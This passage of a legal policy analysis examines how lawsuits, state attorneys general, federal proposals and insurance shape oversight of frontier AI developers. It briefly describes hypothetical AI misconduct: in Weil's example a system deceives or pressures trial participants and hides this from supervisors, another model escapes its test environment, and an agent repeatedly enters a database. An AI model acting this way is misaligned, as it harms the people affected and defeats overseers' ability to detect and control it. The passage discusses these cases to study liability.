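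Federal expertise is a better reason for a national law. Bullock argues that no state can match the Commerce Department's capacity to write and update technical rules. Under California's law, xAI can comply by publishing a safety plan that describes its practices only in general terms. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards for them, and developers pay their own auditors, who therefore have a reason to be lenient. A federal agency that licensed the auditors could address both problems if its leaders wanted to. Bullock doubts that the current Secretary of Commerce would make this a priority.

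Federal rules could provide these benefits without ending any of the suits against OpenAI. But if those suits continued, developers would not have the single national standard that the sponsors promise, because a company could pass every federal audit and still face a nuisance claim in San Francisco and a consumer-protection claim in Des Moines.

### The White House Accord

While Congress debated, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

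The administration added deadlines on December 3. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before the standards are set.

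The accord cannot override state law or create penalties because Congress did not vote on it. A company that missed the December deadline would not owe the $1 million a day that the FRONTIER Act would impose for many violations. A developer that never signed has no duties under the accord, and a later president could abandon it without asking Congress.

A broken commitment could still support a deception claim under Section 5 or a state consumer-protection statute. Missing a deadline would not be enough, because the company may have sincerely meant to meet it. The case would be much stronger if the company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had. A hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier could plausibly rely on that statement, but it would be harder to show that the statement influenced a teenager choosing a chatbot.

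It is unclear whether the FTC would bring that case. Ferguson also co-chairs the President's AI task force, so he might have to sue a company for breaking a commitment he was trying to persuade it to keep. State attorneys general could sue without waiting for him, and California's case against OpenAI already relies partly on the company's promises about how it monitored its tests.

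## Whether the patchwork helps oversight of frontier systems

This table compares the main AI actions with one case each from the early internet and cryptocurrency.

| Action | Enforcer and law | Before or after harm | Whom it binds | Information it forced out | Did it outlast a change of officeholder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe and Gardena crashes | County prosecutors; criminal law | After | The two drivers | Little about the companies | Courts passed the sentences, so a successor could not cancel them |
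| Fake nude images | San Francisco's city attorney; unfair competition law | After | One website operator | Little | Untested |
| *Garcia* | A parent; product liability and negligence | After | The parties | Little before it settled | No officeholder involved |
| ChatGPT injury cases | Families and other plaintiffs; product liability and negligence | After | Nobody yet | Little so far | No officeholder involved |
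| *Bartz* | Authors; copyright | After | Anthropic and the authors' class | Where Anthropic got its books | No officeholder involved |
| Rite Aid | FTC; Section 5 | After | Rite Aid | How often the system gave false alerts | Yes, until the chain closed |
| Rytr | FTC; Section 5 | Before any proven harm | Rytr, for a year | How many reviews subscribers generated | No |
| OpenAI's restructuring | California and Delaware; charity law | Before | OpenAI | Regular meetings and advance notice of changes | Untested |
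| ChatGPT consumer suits | Florida, Oregon and eight other states; mainly consumer law | After | Nobody yet | Little so far | Untested |
| Attack on Hugging Face | California; unfair competition and nuisance | After the attack, before any release | Nobody yet | Redacted copies of a few dozen messages | Untested |
| *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* | A brokerage firm; libel | After | Prodigy | How Prodigy moderated posts | Congress overruled it in under nine months |
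| SEC suit against Coinbase | SEC; securities law | No customer losses alleged | Nobody | Little | No |

Most of these actions followed a death, an injury or an attack, though the conditions on OpenAI's restructuring are the main exception. No action in the table sets a safety duty for more than one frontier developer. New officeholders dropped only two of these actions, the Rytr order and the Coinbase suit, and both came from federal agencies.

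### Arguments that it hinders oversight

Fathom, an AI policy organisation, objects that when rules come from lawsuits, courts decide what a developer should have done only after someone has been hurt, and the judges and juries are not experts. A jury in the 2030s might have to decide whether a company ran the right safety tests in 2026, when specialists disagreed about which tests mattered and the company could not know what the jury would say.

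*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an alternative in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers who opted in. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort suits (claims for compensation by injured people) over customers' misuse of their models. That protection would help OpenAI against claims by victims of the Florida State University shooting, but not with the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer was involved. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Ball accepts that people who want more liability are sincere and have a point about encouraging competition on safety.

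The political scientist Paul Nolette is more worried about who makes the rules. *Commandeering Federalism* (Nolette, 2016) describes attorneys general who threaten companies with untested legal theories until the companies accept a new, privately negotiated code of conduct. In a series of settlements, drug companies agreed to submit future advertisements to the Food and Drug Administration for approval, a requirement Congress had often considered and rejected. Settlements can only increase regulation, because they cannot remove a company's duties under federal law. An individual attorney general also has little reason to refuse, since the company must follow the code whether ten states sign or fifty, and a state that stays out gives up its share of the money.

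Critics also suspect attorneys general of chasing headlines. *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* (Lemos and Young, 2018) mostly defends state suits but finds that campaigns for the office have become more competitive and expensive. In 2012, seven candidates raised more than $1 million each, and one raised $13.9 million.

The AI cases give this suspicion some support. Eleven states have sued OpenAI, but no state appears to have sued Anthropic, Google or Meta over similar attacks by their models. Suing the maker of the best-known chatbot brings the most publicity, but it also protects the most users, so the choice of target doesn't prove a bad motive.

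### Arguments that it helps

Lemos and Young argue that if states could not sue, class-action lawyers and campaign groups, who are not accountable to voters, would sue instead.

In a November 2025 letter to Congress, 36 attorneys general warned that broad preemption would undermine states' ability to respond quickly to new AI risks, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* counts 22 Democrats and 11 Republicans among the signers. But the letter supports the case for lawsuits only indirectly, because its examples were mostly new state statutes, on subjects such as deepfakes and rent-setting software. Six of the eleven states now suing OpenAI did not sign it.

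Having many enforcers also makes it harder for an industry to escape all of them. Oregon, for example, sued Coinbase after the SEC dropped its own case against the company. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one central agency. Courts can also apply a general duty of care to each new system, while a regulator has to keep rewriting its rules.

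States and federal agencies sometimes cooperate. *The Dual Role of State Attorneys General in American Federalism* (Nolette, 2017) found that attorneys general fought the Obama administration in court while also coordinating more with federal officials.

Supporters also claim that lawsuits pressure Congress and force companies to disclose what they know. The evidence for both claims is mixed.

### Why paying afterwards may not be enough

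Some scholars think lawsuits are useful but should not be the main tool for preventing a catastrophe. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called tort law the best way to regulate AI and wrote that detailed regulation might be premature. He now argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the United States urgently needs rules that apply before harm occurs, because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

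His main reason is that a company cannot pay more than it has. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. Suppose that it is under strict liability, which means it must pay for the damage however careful it was. Multiplying out his figures gives these results:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage to the public | Expected loss to the developer | Developer's total expected cost |
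|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

A developer that cares only about money will choose the basic programme, because it cannot lose more than its $5 billion. The comprehensive programme would cost another $190 million and reduce the expected damage to the public by $1.8 billion.

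Negligence law, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, does somewhat better here. A developer that bought the comprehensive programme might persuade a jury that it had been careful, and so keep its $5 billion. But juries make mistakes and trials are expensive, so Ramakrishnan thinks the problem would remain severe.

He adds that a lawsuit can make a struggling company more reckless. A developer that expects to lose a ruinous case has little left to protect, so it may rush to release a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

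*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, outlines a model strict liability bill for states or Congress. A frontier developer would be liable, without proof of a defect or carelessness, if its model caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to businesses that use their models. The bill would make it much easier for victims to win, but it would apply only once the damage was enormous, and it would not help victims collect from an insolvent developer.

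### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts charge AI companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because a company may be unable to pay for the harm afterward. Courts would impose the charge in near misses, where a system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused far more. The company would pay punitive damages, which are added to the victims' compensation.

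In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough people honestly, it tricks or pressures some into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug seriously harms 100 participants.

1. Each participant suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.
2. The jury finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.
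3. The expected cost of that risk is 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
4. The court divides the $2 billion among the participants, who each receive $20 million on top of their compensation.

The developer owes $2.01 billion instead of $10 million. A large company could pay that, and a company that expected to owe that much would have a strong reason to check for hidden misbehaviour before deploying the system.

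Existing law makes such an award very difficult. States generally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that plaintiffs will rarely be able to prove either. He wants courts or legislatures to drop that requirement. Even without it, the award in his example is 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional, though Weil points to some precedents for high multiples. In 2007 the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, who would include nearly all the potential victims of the catastrophe Weil describes. An ordinary statute could not remove these constitutional limits.

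The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million, and at 2% they would rise to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is only partly convincing, because a regulator who orders a developer to isolate its test systems must think the danger is serious but doesn't have to choose between 0.02% and 2%.

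A more basic problem is that dangerous systems may not produce near misses. If only one in ten equally risky deployments led to a lawsuit like this, a developer would expect to pay about $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. A court could multiply the award by ten to make up the difference, but many developers could not pay it. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if warning shots are unlikely.

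Developers might also learn to prevent the small harms without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. For example, they could train a model to stop deceiving people in clinical trials without making it more trustworthy elsewhere. In the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, Weil calls this a real danger. He would award the extra damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

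The attack on Hugging Face resembles the near misses Weil has in mind, because the visible damage was limited but the same loss of control could have hurt many more people. His proposed penalties would depend on how much worse the attack could have been, while California's depend on how many violations a judge counts. Potential harm is a better measure of what the public needs protection from, but it is much harder to prove.

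Because the first such verdict could take years, Weil wants legislatures to announce the rules in advance and require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A cautious insurer could then block a project before it hurt anyone. Weil was still recommending both measures in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

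Insurers have not done this job well for computer security. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details and set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry. A company that improved its security often paid no less. A wave of ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 caught insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers have even less data on AI accidents than on cyberattacks.

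In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks a narrower insurance requirement could succeed. A specialised insurer would cover a few developers, who would ideally own it, against catastrophes only. The developers would have a reason to monitor each other, since they would all pay for one developer's disaster. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, although it did not fund the research. His design addresses the weak incentives that Schwarcz and Wolff found, but even a specialised insurer would have to guess what to charge for covering a disaster that has never happened.

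Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about strict liability. Weil argues that negligence law makes companies adopt only safety measures that are already well established, while strict liability rewards them for inventing better ones. He also thinks negligence law fails when nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, because the court cannot name a precaution the company should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In the defences he found, each AI developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, and none called its model's behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. He also worries that strict liability would discourage useful releases, such as an open model that helps far more people defend computers than attack them.

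Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that liability is a poor way to provide public goods such as safety research, because a company that pays for the research captures only part of the benefit. He would subsidise such goods separately. But he thinks liability has one political advantage over regulation. In an exchange published by the Institute for Law & AI, he points out that people don't have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. If the optimists are right, there will be few injuries and developers will pay little.

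### Conflicting or converging demands

Enforcers' demands on chatbot companies are mostly compatible. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states suing in October accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and doing too little to find out which users are children. Florida makes similar claims, and Oregon wants better age checks, as did the attorneys general in the Character.AI bankruptcy. One well-designed product could satisfy nearly all of these demands. Where some are stricter than others, a company can usually follow the strictest, as it can with the states' deadlines for reporting incidents.

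Some of these demands conflict. A chatbot company may be unable to satisfy both a Colorado law and the FTC's proposed view of altered answers. The prosecutors who wrote about gun violence want staff to read high-risk conversations, which would worry people who want chatbots to collect less private information. Still, these disagreements are about difficult policies and would remain if Congress took over.

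Past multistate cases often ended with one set of rules for everyone. The 1998 tobacco settlement, worth $206 billion, restricted advertising throughout the country and came to cover nearly every cigarette maker in the American market. Lemos and Young conclude that it might as well have been a federal law. Nolette explains that companies prefer a single deal with every state to fighting up to fifty separate cases. He thinks attorneys general impose too much uniformity and leave states no room to experiment, which is almost the opposite of the usual complaint about a patchwork.

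The cost of reaching that single deal is a stronger objection to the patchwork than conflicting duties. OpenAI has to defend itself in eleven states over many of the same facts, as well as in private suits. It can afford to, but smaller companies may not survive even one case. ROSS Intelligence and LabMD both blamed legal action for their closure. Their failures show how expensive litigation can be, but offer little evidence of the routine cost of following an existing rule. A fair comparison with federal regulation would have to include both costs.

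In an abstract published on LexBlog, the law professor Mark Geistfeld identifies a less obvious expense of strict liability. Many injured people already have health insurance, so if developers must also insure themselves against those injuries, customers will pay for much of the same coverage again through higher prices. Strict liability could then leave customers worse off even if it prevented some accidents. This is a good argument against strict liability for everyday injuries, but a weaker one for catastrophes, which ordinary policies may not cover.

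### Training and internal use

Most of the suits concern products that people could already use. Copyright cases cover training, but they concern the source of the data rather than the safety of the resulting model. The main attempts to control what happens before release are California's suit over Hugging Face, Iowa's count on autonomous agents and Florida's request to restrict new models. No court appears to have ruled on any of them.

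The law could in principle apply to such accidents. In May 2024, more than two years before the attack on Hugging Face, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the company might be liable for careless testing. Ramakrishnan agrees that negligence law, unlike product liability, covers escapes like this.

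But negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage, and AI agents can cause other kinds of harm. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly gets into someone's database without destroying anything, forcing the owner to spend a lot of money investigating and improving security. Tort law currently offers that owner nothing unless a court creates a new duty. Many victims of escaped agents could be in this position. Public officials therefore matter more for accidents during testing than for injuries to chatbot users, because California can sue for a nuisance or for misleading the public without showing that an agent broke anything.

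A suit of this kind can start only after an accident. If a company trains a dangerous model and the model does not escape, nobody has been hurt and there may be no case to bring. At that stage the public depends on arrangements made in advance, such as the powers of OpenAI's safety committee.

### Disclosure and secrecy

Lawsuits can reveal facts that a company would prefer to keep private. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week and that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan cites these allegations as evidence that plaintiffs will investigate how a company behaved as well as what its chatbot wrote, partly because a jury angry at the company may award more. He also cites research that found private lawsuits helped start car recalls. Studies of other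 industries suggest that reputational damage can deter a company more than the money it has to pay.

The same threat gives companies a reason not to look for problems. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that the developer knew, which can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially harmful in AI because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do. Drug companies and carmakers face similar lawsuits, but regulators also require them to test their products and report problems.

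Computer security is again a cautionary example. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers overseeing investigations of break-ins sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case it is used in court. As a result, even insurers often can't tell which safeguards work.

OpenAI kept disclosing failures after California began investigating, but the state had not yet sued, so this is weak evidence that companies remain willing to disclose them when they face lawsuits.

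Schwarcz and Wolff prefer the reporting duties in California's SB 53 to broader liability, because reports would give insurers and governments better data on which safeguards work. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also encourage openness by making developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate and disclose harm they caused. He suggests that directors could be personally liable for some catastrophes if their company had not hired independent evaluators. He doubts that these changes would be enough, because a company that never looks for a problem may never get caught.

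### The effect on legislation

Lawsuits sometimes replace legislation instead of speeding it up. The tobacco companies and the attorneys general both asked Congress to turn an earlier national settlement into law, and Congress refused. The states then settled without Congress, which did not give the Food and Drug Administration broad power over tobacco until 2009, more than ten years later. Lemos and Young expected that a multistate settlement over the 2017 data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax might likewise make national privacy regulation unnecessary.

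Congress has sometimes acted faster when a case threatened a whole industry, as the Prodigy ruling did, but often did so to protect that industry. In 2005, for example, it gave gun makers broad immunity after many cities had sued them.

Lemos and Young warn that such a reaction is more likely if state suits look bitterly partisan. The suits against OpenAI don't look that way. Republicans founded their own association of attorneys general in 1999 to stop what they called "government lawsuit abuse", but eight of the eleven attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans. That should make it harder for either party in Congress to dismiss the suits as the other party's project.

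So far, state AI statutes have done more than state lawsuits to get Congress to consider AI rules. The House passed its moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, before any state had sued OpenAI, and the bills that followed would still allow most of these suits. Congress might try to block more of them if a court ordered OpenAI to stop training models or pay tens of billions of dollars.
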